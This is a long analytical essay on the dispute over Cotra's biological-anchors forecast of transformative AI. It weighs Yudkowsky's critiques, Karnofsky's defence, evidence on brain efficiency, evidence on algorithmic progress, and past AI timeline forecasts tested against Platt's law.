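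Yudkowsky accepts that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now says the biological estimate, on its own terms, is very little evidence about when AGI will arrive. He separately thinks, based on his own model of the world, that Cotra's timelines "happen to be too long".

The revised position is consistent. Suppose someone rolls dice to guess when a train leaves and gets nine in the evening, while a friend has heard that it leaves in the morning. The friend can say both that the dice are useless and that nine o'clock is too late. But the friend thinks nine is too late only because of what they heard, which is no evidence that dice tend to give late answers.

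The concession greatly weakens the charge that the forecast is too late. Yudkowsky still has his own forecast, but he doesn't show how he arrived at it. Adam Shimi, defending him in the comments, also took the passage to mean that the method is bad and happens to give a later date than Yudkowsky's own model. Readers who don't already trust that model have no reason here to change their own forecasts.

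The argument from routes that need less compute still holds if brain-sized networks would work. It should therefore persuade anyone who thinks they would, including Cotra, who gave a 90% probability that one of her anchors would be enough. Yudkowsky more or less presents it this way after his concession. He describes the shift between the two anchors as "a clever argument" that might help people who insist on using biology to make mostly the same errors and get a slightly better answer. He looks instead to an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a home computer from 1995. Kokotajlo accepted the condition and so could draw a conclusion that Yudkowsky couldn't. He thought that the OpenPhil character was right, that the long-horizon and even the medium-horizon anchor were soft upper bounds, and that a forecast centred on 2050 was therefore too late.

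### A bound or a central estimate

Cotra had considered the same argument in her report, more than a year before Yudkowsky published his essay. In passages that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she wrote that once transformative AI is affordable by one route, somebody may well have developed it by that route "or any cheaper route". Her model gives the probability that one route will be affordable by each year, so if that route works, the true probability that transformative AI has been developed by each year should be higher, and the dates earlier. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident of this and found the argument more convincing than she did. Some of them also put more weight on the anchors that require less compute.

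Cotra nevertheless called the forecast a "rough central estimate". Astral Codex Ten describes this as a compromise, because she also saw reasons to treat the forecast as a lower bound. The model assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as somebody can pay for the computation, but developers also need suitable data, and they may have to test the system's reliability and satisfy regulators. Cotra expected these obstacles to matter most in the short term, because a few years is little time to build the necessary infrastructure. She therefore thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by a year such as 2025, but understated it by a year such as 2075, by which time researchers would probably have found an entirely different path. She also read each anchor as representing many unknown methods of similar difficulty, so the model already allowed for some of the alternatives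 Yudkowsky had in mind. She admitted to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a better analysis would have kept separate.

Her examples suggest, but don't settle, which way the model errs around 2050, halfway between those two dates. Thirty years is long enough to collect data and build test facilities, so the obstacles she lists should be much smaller by then, while the chance that somebody has found a method that needs less compute keeps growing. On her own reasoning, then, the median looks more likely to be too late than too early. The only strong reason to think otherwise is that there may be a deeper obstacle, such as a task that no amount of training can teach, and the 10% probability that none of the anchors is enough already covers part of that possibility.

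Karnofsky defends the forecast by giving it a more modest purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the criticisms put to him, including that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in a single giant training run. He expects narrow AI systems to become useful first and to bring in money, data and attention. Better designs would then make the systems gradually broader, until some combination of them can automate enough scientific work. He contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature and so can be used to estimate a particular value. Her model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter.

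Karnofsky thinks the model can still show which dates would be surprising. Cotra projects that by 2060, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, even on tasks that take massive computation to attempt once. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have performed. If transformative AI still hadn't arrived after decades of having that much computation available, Karnofsky would want to know why. He turns this into probabilities, which he shifts somewhat toward later dates because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof.

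| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Treating the forecast as a bound is a good answer to the charge that the calculation is worthless, because a bound requires only that the route in the calculation would probably work, not that developers follow it. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it would. Yudkowsky calls the assumption tentative and probably false. Karnofsky doubts that the exact design of GPT would be enough, but he calls a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true" because he thinks something not far from GPT is a strong contender, especially with decades to improve the training.

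The upper-bound answer does much less to defend the dates, because it limits only how late AGI can plausibly be. It supports the lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges, but not his view that a probability above 50% by 2036 would be hard to understand. He bases that view on other considerations: long training horizons would make training unaffordable, 15 years may be too short to assemble the right data, and he sees no particular reason to expect a new paradigm so soon. He acknowledges most of this in his reply to Yudkowsky, where he writes that the report gives people who expect AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology no positive argument to change their minds.

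The bounding interpretation defends the framework by no longer treating 2052 as the most reasonable single date for AGI, which Yudkowsky thought was too late. A reader who treats 2052 as a soft upper bound should already expect AGI before then. Yudkowsky's objection applies to readers who took 2052 as the most reasonable date, as Cotra had encouraged them to do by calling it a central estimate.

### How wasteful is the brain?

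Yudkowsky has another reason to expect AGI to need less computation than biological comparisons suggest. He is very confident that, with enough knowledge, people could build a mind as capable as a human one that does fewer operations per second than a brain. If so, even the running speed Cotra takes from the brain is higher than an AGI would need.

Yudkowsky argues that chips are precise as well as fast. A precise machine can easily imitate a noisy one, but a network of noisy synapses needs a great many parts to do exact arithmetic. He also argues that the brain is inefficient. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel for living cells, may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to perfect it, and nearly everything in the cell depends on it. Neurons are much younger, and they have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each signal.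 Yudkowsky says this makes the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. General intelligence is more recent still, and he concludes that the brain's "software" can't be even 1% as efficient as the theoretical best.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, disputed the half-million figure in the comments and then at length in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). The thermodynamic limit here is the Landauer limit, the least energy a device must turn into heat to erase one bit of information. Cannell points out that the usual figure for this limit applies only to a device that is wrong half the time or takes infinitely long, and that a useful device needs more energy. He also argues that a synapse does something harder than flipping a bit, because it multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, which takes about 100,000 charged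 particles at eight-bit precision. Both brains and chips also consist mostly of wiring, and sending a signal along a wire takes energy for every nanometre. He estimates that reliable signalling through the brain's wiring would need about one watt, a substantial share of the ten watts he allows for the whole brain.

Cannell concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a computer of any size. Yudkowsky's figure for the gap is nearly six orders of magnitude. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth" on the subject. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues against Cannell.

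The two sides partly have different limits in mind. One defender of Yudkowsky's figure pointed out that a well-designed computer could send a photon or two down an optical fibre instead of pumping ions, so a brain could pump ions with as little energy as possible and still be an inefficient computer. Cannell answered that optical parts are far too large for the short connections that make up most of a brain or a chip. He added that he only needed to show that the brain is near the limit for conventional hardware, because he was arguing about what an AGI running on ordinary chips could do in the near future. The brain could well be near that limit even if it is far from the limit set by physics.

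If Cannell is right, his conclusion weakens Yudkowsky's argument about keys and locks. Cannell argues that an efficient brain would show what efficient intelligence has to look like, so an AGI would use computation and data in predictable, brain-like amounts. That wouldn't mean AGI is far away, though. He estimates that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model in about a month for about $1 million. At Cotra's 2020 price, $1 million buys 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the raw lifetime anchor and more than eleven orders of magnitude below her median for the medium-horizon network. So someone can think the brain is nearly as efficient as possible and still think Cotra greatly overestimated the computation needed to match it.

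Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay told Cannell that he had missed the point, because Yudkowsky's claim was about computational efficiency and Cannell had discussed energy. A calculator, for example, may use more energy per operation than a neuron uses per signal, but it multiplies two four-digit numbers in far fewer operations than a person doing it mentally, and uses less energy overall. Cannell replied that energy is one of the standard measures of how good computing hardware is. He agreed that software efficiency, which *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out, matters a great deal for complex tasks.

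The commenter's distinction is correct, and it also weakens Yudkowsky's evidence. Cotra's forecast counts operations, so the energy a neuron uses for each one hardly affects it. Even if the factor of half a million is exactly right, it doesn't show how many operations an AGI will need. At most, it is an example of evolution leaving a recent design far from perfect, which makes it plausible that the brain's software is wasteful too, though nobody in the exchange measured that waste.

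Engineers may also be slow to develop software more efficient than the brain's. Karnofsky would not bet that an AGI built in the coming decades will run software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's, whatever is possible in principle. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that brains learn over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models use. Those models are remarkably capable despite using so much more energy.

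## Can a steady rate of algorithmic progress stand in for new methods?

Cotra's model has a term for better algorithms, which for most anchors halves the required computation every two to three years, up to a cap. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the OpenPhil character asks why this term can't also cover new methods, since they too reduce the required computation. Yudkowsky replies that a new method would use computation in a different way, not just make Cotra's training run more efficient.

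### GPT-2 and Go

Yudkowsky tests the assumption against past progress. If the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, somebody using methods from a few years ago should get today's results with a few times more computation.

His first example is GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. It uses the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that nearly all later language models also use. Two years is about one halving, so a network of an older design should match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. His second example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional Go players in 2015 and 2016. AlphaGo came about ten years after 2006, or three to four halvings, so the methods of 2006 should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. From 2006 to 2021, the computation required should fall by a factor of about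 50.

Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly wrong. In 2006, researchers were just starting to publish ways to train networks of more than a few layers, and he recalls that even those methods failed on networks with a dozen layers. A year later, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, combined several statistical methods, none of which involved an enormous training phase. He thinks fifty times more computing power would not have made up for what people didn't know.

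The OpenPhil character insists that the model fits the past very well. When Yudkowsky asks how, he notes in place of a reply that he cannot predict the answer. He predicts that he would respond that anyone looking back can choose, from a thousand possible trends, one that happened to hold. He was around at the time and doesn't remember anybody forecasting the shape of AI in 2020.

Cotra gave her answer in the comments on the essay. It depends on what she means by the "compute requirements" of a task in a given year, which she defines with a thought experiment:

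1. A team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, starts a project in that year to solve the task.
2. The team has as much money as it wants, even if that is more than exists in the world. It can buy unlimited computation, data and unskilled labour at that year's prices.
3. It has a few years, perhaps two to five, to produce a program that works.
4. The requirement is the amount of computation the team would buy under the best plan it could come up with.

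She admitted that this was convoluted, but it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought. She wanted to keep the idea that the computation a task needs falls over time, while allowing for the fact that nobody can turn computation into a solution instantly. She thought a good team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

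Her definition makes the GPT-2 test easy to pass. A team that started in 2017 and worked for two years would finish in the year GPT-2 came out, and could have made the same discoveries along the way. The Go test is harder because a team that started in 2006 would have to finish by about 2011, several years before AlphaGo and before the deep learning boom of the 2010s. Perhaps unlimited computers would have led that team to deep learning early, but this can't be tested.

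Cotra can reject Yudkowsky's test as he states it, because she never assumed that the team would be limited to old methods. But her requirement for any year then depends on discoveries that people had not yet made, so estimating it means judging how inventive they would have been. This is close to Yudkowsky's suspicion that the model has informal parameters that someone can adjust after the fact.

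### Does hardware bring the new methods with it?

A steady rate would be easier to defend if new methods appeared whenever people had enough computation to use them. This is roughly Shulman's view, which he based on computation having grown much faster than human effort in AI. He acknowledged that if both had grown at the same rate, their growth alone would not show which mattered more. To separate their effects, he pointed to experiments that run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, to sudden changes such as the arrival of graphics chips for general computing, and to data on how well computation and labour each predict results in individual papers. He thought this evidence tended to show that hardware contributed more.

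The blogger dynomight tells the history of GPT-2 in a similar way. Language models existed two decades ago but weren't very good. As computation got cheaper, researchers tried more demanding models, and the results attracted more researchers and money, which led to more ideas. Even so, dynomight guesses that people rebuilding after a collapse of civilisation would create such models on weaker computers than we did, which suggests that hardware was not the only constraint.

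Kosoy objected that a constant amount of research doesn't mean constant algorithms. A workforce of fixed size keeps making discoveries, so knowledge grows even if the workforce doesn't. She also gave three counterexamples to the idea that more computation can replace better methods:

- Alpha-beta pruning, the classic way for a game program to skip moves that can't affect its choice, would not match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computation.
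- Support vector machines, a popular way to classify data before deep learning, would not match the best image classifiers.
- Chatbots in the style of Eliza, a program from the 1960s that answered from a script, would not match GPT-3 at any size.

The alignment researcher Mark Xu replied with a model that tries to accommodate both sides. In his model, each algorithm improves with added computation over a certain range, and the returns diminish steeply beyond it. Within an old algorithm's small range, a new one may not do much better, and Xu guessed that its advantage might be worth about a factor of ten in computation. The new algorithm helps mainly because it keeps improving beyond that range. Xu therefore counts most of the resulting improvement as hardware progress, although the algorithm "unlocked" the computation.

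As Kosoy had noted, this kind of argument works only if people find good algorithms soon after they can afford to run them. It also requires performance to rise smoothly from one algorithm to the next. She found this suspicious because there is no obvious reason for very different algorithms to lie on one smooth curve. Xu's model also left her unsure what Cotra's central quantity meant. If the algorithms of 2020 stop improving with more computation before they reach AGI, no realistic amount of computation is equivalent to a better algorithm, so there is no quantity to halve every two to three years.

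Astral Codex Ten found Shulman's side persuasive and condensed it to "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". That suggests new methods will arrive, but Cotra also needs to know how much computation they will save. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that software could adapt to hardware as Shulman described and still change the computation AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, in ways much harder to predict than the price of chips.

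### Chess

Chess programs have played on ordinary computers for decades, and people can still run the old ones, so the two kinds of progress are easier to separate. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest versions of Stockfish, which judge positions with a neural network, because he wanted to count only the computation a program uses during a game, not the computation used to develop it.

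A team with modern software could have won in 1995 using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation, while a team with modern hardware could have won spending far less than a thousandth as much money on computation. By this measure, hardware mattered more, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

The ranking reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015. A team with 1995 software would need an impossible amount of computation, because the old program gains very little from more of it at that level. On a graph with computation on the horizontal axis and playing strength on the vertical axis, the new program's curve is above the old one's and keeps rising after the old one has nearly flattened. The computation saved by better software is the horizontal distance between the curves at a given strength. That distance is a factor of 50 at the strength of the 1995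 champion, and it grows at higher strengths without any obvious limit.

In Steiner's toy version, a program's strength is log(log C) + t, where C is computation and t is time, with the t term representing steady improvement in software. If computation grows exponentially, so that C = eᵗ, strength becomes log t + t and rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware therefore contributes more than software at first and less later, although neither trend has changed. Steiner warned against reading too much into a guess about chess and thought other problems might behave differently.

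The reversal matters for Cotra's forecast because she combines a rate from one end of the graph with a requirement from the other. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation newer methods needed to reach a standard from 2012. That is like measuring how little computation modern software would need to win in 1995. But the requirement for 2020 is the computation that existing methods, or ones a team could find within a few years, would need for something far beyond anything they had done. That is like estimating how much computation a 1995 program would need to play at the level of 2015. A rate measured on old achievements may greatly understate how much computation new methods save on future achievements.

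The factor of 50, over about 20 years, also amounts to one halving every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed. Someone who took this rate from chess would have missed most of what better software made possible.

Recent figures for language models mostly use old targets too. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying he can train a model to GPT-2's standard for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Better methods and better chips both contributed to that saving. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that the computation needed for a GPT-3-level model has fallen by a factor of 170, whereas Cotra's rate would allow a factor of at most eight by 2026. It also agrees with Shulman that some of these gains might never have happened without more computation for experiments.

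### Old and new networks at different sizes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in their use of training computation between 2012 and 2023. They ran experiments to try to find out which inventions were responsible. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

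They first swapped individual components of a small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes mattered little. A newer way of encoding each word's position in a sentence cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input, cut it by 1.17. The gains also overlapped. Four improvements made since 2017 together gave a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

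They then trained networks of many sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared Transformers of up to 29 million parameters with LSTMs, a standard design for language before the Transformer, of up to about 20 million. Both learned from the same collection of web text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design. For each, they fitted a curve of the form

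L − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵅ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts text, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no network can avoid. C is training computation and A is a constant. The exponent α determines how quickly more computation improves the network. It was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with 2017-style components, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the savings from the newer components stay about the same at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so it falls further behind as computation grows. To meet a modest standard of prediction, it needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer, and to meet a stricter one it needed 29 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training budgets of 2017, the ratio was about 77. With these exponents, the ratio nearly doubles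 each time the LSTM's computation increases tenfold.

This settles the GPT-2 half of Yudkowsky's test in his favour, as long as the old methods stay unchanged. If the curves hold, a pre-Transformer network would need at least dozens of times GPT-2's computation, rather than the factor of two he derived from Cotra's rate. Cotra's imaginary team could still avoid needing that extra computation by inventing the Transformer. The experiments did not cover Go.

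The comparison with LSTMs also closely fits Xu's earlier guess that a new algorithm might be worth about a factor of ten at small scales and much more at large ones. The LSTM kept improving in these experiments, but gained less from each increase in computation. Cannell had come even closer in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he wrote that the important advances tend to change how performance scales with computation. He thought this was Yudkowsky's point.

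### What a single rate hides

Gundlach and colleagues used their curves to reconstruct the period from 2012 to 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain at about 10²² FLOP, a budget based on the general trend among notable models for 2023. The largest training runs that year used more. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two changes make up 88% of the gain.

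At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20. Over 11 years, that is one halving every two and a half years, in the middle of Cotra's range, compared with one every 11 months at 10²² FLOP. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how much computation a developer has, and a model that treats it as a function of time alone leaves this out.

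The rate also depends on the method a forecaster starts from. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers built with mixture-of-experts, Yudkowsky's example of a route that might be more efficient. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Cotra started from 2020, when researchers already had the Transformer, so she could not count the largest gain of the period again. Repeating it would require somebody to find another design that scales better.

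This supports Yudkowsky's view that big changes of method matter most and that nobody can predict when they will come. Kokotajlo had drawn a similar conclusion in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought ordinary improvement was probably slower than one halving every two and a half years, that occasional breakthroughs were much faster, and that the average rate was faster than Cotra's but very hard to predict. Karnofsky, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone should confidently expect a new paradigm by 2040. Deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade, and he suspected that the field had changed methods more often before then because those methods were achieving less. But the Transformer is a kind of deep learning, so a change large enough to upset a steady rate can happen without a new paradigm in Karnofsky's sense.

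Shulman's case for hardware also has some support. Most of the gain from the Transformer appeared only because developers kept building larger models, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computation may explain more of the apparent trend than a regular supply of inventions does. If so, better algorithms and larger budgets reinforce each other. If budgets keep growing, Cotra's separate, slower rate makes her dates too late. If budgets stop growing, algorithmic progress should slow too, but in her model it continues until it reaches the cap. Linking algorithmic progress to computation would make early dates more likely while computation grows quickly, and a long delay more likely if it doesn't.

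The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The reconstruction extends curves from small networks across about five orders of magnitude of computation. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to nearly 36,000, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments leave out improvements in training data and the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, so they cannot provide a corrected halving time for Cotra's forecast.

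## Did the forecast land thirty years out because forecasts usually do?

When the OpenPhil character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mentions Cotra's halving time for algorithms, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering what "tunable underdetermined parameters" made the model hit thirty years so exactly. He is alluding to Platt's law, a half-serious rule from Charles Platt that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's report came out in 2020, and she rounded its median to 2050. Yudkowsky thinks thirty years has sounded reasonable to forecasters since the 1980s, and he suspects that a model with enough adjustable inputs will produce that figure whatever the evidence.

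This suspicion is about how Cotra arrived at her number, and it is separate from the argument that we can't learn anything about AGI from a brain's computation. Someone's reasoning could be good or bad whether they forecast seven years or thirty.

The inputs were uncertain enough to allow what Yudkowsky suspects. The simplified version of Cotra's calculation gives 2046. With the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, it gives about 2039, and with no algorithmic progress, about 2070. Changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can therefore move the date from 19 years after the report to 50. But Cotra gave a reason for choosing a halving time longer than 16 months, and nobody in the dispute showed that she chose it with a date in mind. One commenter assumed, without offering evidence, that she had tuned the weights on the anchors to give a believable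 median, and approved because such a report might persuade people who expected AGI around 2100.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* gives a better reason to think that a sense of what is reasonable affects such dates. He writes that he and Cotra both tend to shift their estimates later because of the burden of proof, though she shifts hers less. Such a shift moves a forecast toward what people already find believable, but it remains an open question whether those people were Cotra's own community.

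A sound forecasting method should give roughly the same date when applied in earlier years, whereas a habit of saying "thirty years" gives a date that recedes. The OpenPhil character says that Cotra's method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. Karnofsky doubts that he and Cotra could have made a similar estimate in 1990, because people did not yet know enough for it to make much sense. If he is right, a test on earlier years has to use knowledge that nobody had at the time, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters would have concluded.

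### Does Yudkowsky's case need the law?

In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo wrote that a lot depended on whether Platt's law was true. He read Yudkowsky as claiming that Cotra's model could predict a wide range of dates and that hidden biases had produced its thirty-year forecast. If forecasters typically said 10 years, or 60, there would be less reason to believe that biases were responsible.

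Shimi replied that Platt's law was probably the least important topic in the essay. He said none of the arguments would change if nobody had ever forecast that AGI was thirty years away. He counted six uses of Platt's name in about 20,000 words. He also pointed out that the OpenPhil character answers the remark about tunable parameters with a reproachful "Eliezer", which he took as Yudkowsky's way of signaling that his own remark was unfair.

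Shimi is right about the argument from keys and locks, in which Yudkowsky doesn't mention what other forecasters said. But Yudkowsky also writes, with no sign of joking, that he is indignant partly because forecasters in 2020 still found thirty years reasonable "while the air is filling up with AI smoke". That complaint depends on the law being roughly true.

### The collected forecasts

Kokotajlo posted a chart of past predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, added a line showing where the forecasts would fall if everyone said thirty years. He judged the law well supported for a half-joking rule. Charlie Steiner thought the data were at best semi-decent, and only from 1994 on. He saw a median of about 35 years since then, though the mix of forecasts had changed.

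Karnofsky looked at the same chart and disagreed. He thought a trend fitted to the points would not be very close to Platt's line, and would predict a date more than thirty years away for a report written in 2020. Barnett checked this with an ordinary regression, which finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points, and got a result consistent with Karnofsky's view. On this fit, a typical forecast from 2020 would have given a later date than Cotra's, so there is no special attraction to thirty years to explain.

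Squaring the distances gives a lot of influence to the few very remote dates. Barnett therefore removed every prediction later than 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary, and fitted the line again. The law now looked better, and the median forecast was 25 years out. But removing the latest dates necessarily shortens the intervals, and it affects recent forecasts most. A forecast made in 1960 could look 140 years ahead and stay in the set, while one made in 2020 could look only 80 years ahead.

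The typical interval therefore seems to be 25 to 35 years, depending on which forecasts count, and Cotra's unrounded 32 falls within that range. Astral Codex Ten points out that this is not damning in itself, since there has to be some typical interval. It would be more damaging if the average predicted date moved about one year later every year, because such forecasts could not be tracking a real event. The review finds this roughly true comparing 1960 with today, but not obviously true after 1980.

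The forecasts also vary a great deal around the middle. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed large databases of AI predictions and found widely scattered dates, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and other people. Readers of Cotra's report disagreed almost as much. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used her analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. This is good evidence that the framework doesn't lead everyone to thirty years. It also confirms Yudkowsky's point about loose parameters, since people using the same calculation could end up 25 years apart.

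### What Moravec predicted

Yudkowsky's main example of a failed biological forecast comes from a book by Moravec. As Yudkowsky presents it, Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, 22 years after the book was published. Christiano called this reading uncharitable and probably wrong. The passage he found says that, if progress continued at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the brain's ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to expect AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

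Moravec's own dates for intelligent machines are later still. According to a description of his book *Mind Children* (1988), he thought machines would match humans within forty years, or by 2028. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited the same figure from page 68 of the book. Kirkus Reviews quotes Moravec as believing that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

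Moravec's experience with funding helps explain the gap between 2010 and these dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect enough chips to match a brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for an effort like those at weapons laboratories, and for a suitable supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely. AI and robotics researchers had been stuck for decades with machines that did a million operations per second, so he calculated when a $10,000 computer would do ten trillion, and got about 2020 or 2030. Several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, but roboticists could not use them.

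So Moravec's 2010 date was for the hardware, in a kind of machine he did not expect AI researchers to get. He expected machines to equal people about two decades later. When a commenter cited Moravec's later work, Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after seeing ten more years pass. That is a fair point about Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), but the forty- and fifty-year figures come from 1988.

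Yudkowsky's criticism of Moravec's reasoning still applies after the correction. Moravec argues in the 1998 paper that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware, so he did think intelligence would follow soon after affordable computation. He expected that computation to arrive later than Yudkowsky says he did.

Moravec's forecasts also fit Platt's law badly. During the 1990s he raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold, but computers were getting cheaper faster than he had expected, so his date for a brain-equivalent personal computer stayed at about 2030. If he had always forecast thirty years ahead, that date would have moved later. But his dates for human-level intelligence slipped by more years than had passed between forecasts. His late-1970s essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* describes a way to achieve human equivalence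 "perhaps by the next decade", if the hardware was built. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in 1999, he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which seems to fit Platt's law. But Vinge cites the law in the same paper, and Yudkowsky guesses that he chose the number as a joke at his own expense. Vinge later writes that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky considers this range, 12 to 37 years from the paper's date, the real forecast.

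In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated that matching a human brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. Like Moravec's 2010, this is a date for hardware. Kurzweil expected computing to keep getting cheaper on the same curve for decades afterwards. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that think thousands of times faster than people would not speed this up. Kurzweil replied that their research was what would keep progress on the curve.

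Yudkowsky made his own forecasts as a teenager. He includes one in the essay because Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and thought he should acknowledge it. In January 1999, in a mailing-list post called *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky wrote that either AI or a catastrophe would settle humanity's future by 2025, with 2005 the earliest date and 2040 the latest. By March, in a message that den Otter (1999) quotes, he gave 2020 as his most realistic estimate for a "seed AI", one that improves itself until it surpasses people. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

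In the essay, Yudkowsky lists his 2020 forecast as another failure of the biological trick, but the explanation he gave in September 1999 had nothing to do with brains. He said AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to finish by 2005. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set a target of 2010, which he described as a deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely date. He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his record, warns newcomers against deferring to well-known figures such as him.

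| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputer as fast as a brain before 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Machines equal to humans by 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Yudkowsky | January 1999 | AI or catastrophe by 2025 | 26 |
| Yudkowsky | March 1999 | Self-improving AI in 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | $1,000 computer as fast as a brain in 2023 | 22 |
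| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI in 2052 | 32 |

These people are too few and too famous for their forecasts to test the law. But their intervals show that "a few decades" describes the habit better than "thirty years". Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky should have made that softer claim, that it is suspicious for the forecast in Cotra's report to fall in the same reasonable-sounding range as earlier ones.

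### Too early, or too late?

Yudkowsky's version of this history is a problem for his argument. If Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, he was too early, and so was Yudkowsky in 1999. Astral Codex Ten points out that Yudkowsky says Cotra will be wrong as her predecessors were, while also arguing that her forecast is too late rather than too early. He also admits that he moves his own timelines a little later because events tend to run slower than he guesses.

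The difficulty eases if forecasters really do always say thirty years. Their forecasts will be too early until thirty years before AGI arrives, and too late after that. But this habit makes Cotra's date too late only if AGI arrives before 2050, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky has to establish that from other evidence, such as the recent progress he compares to smoke.

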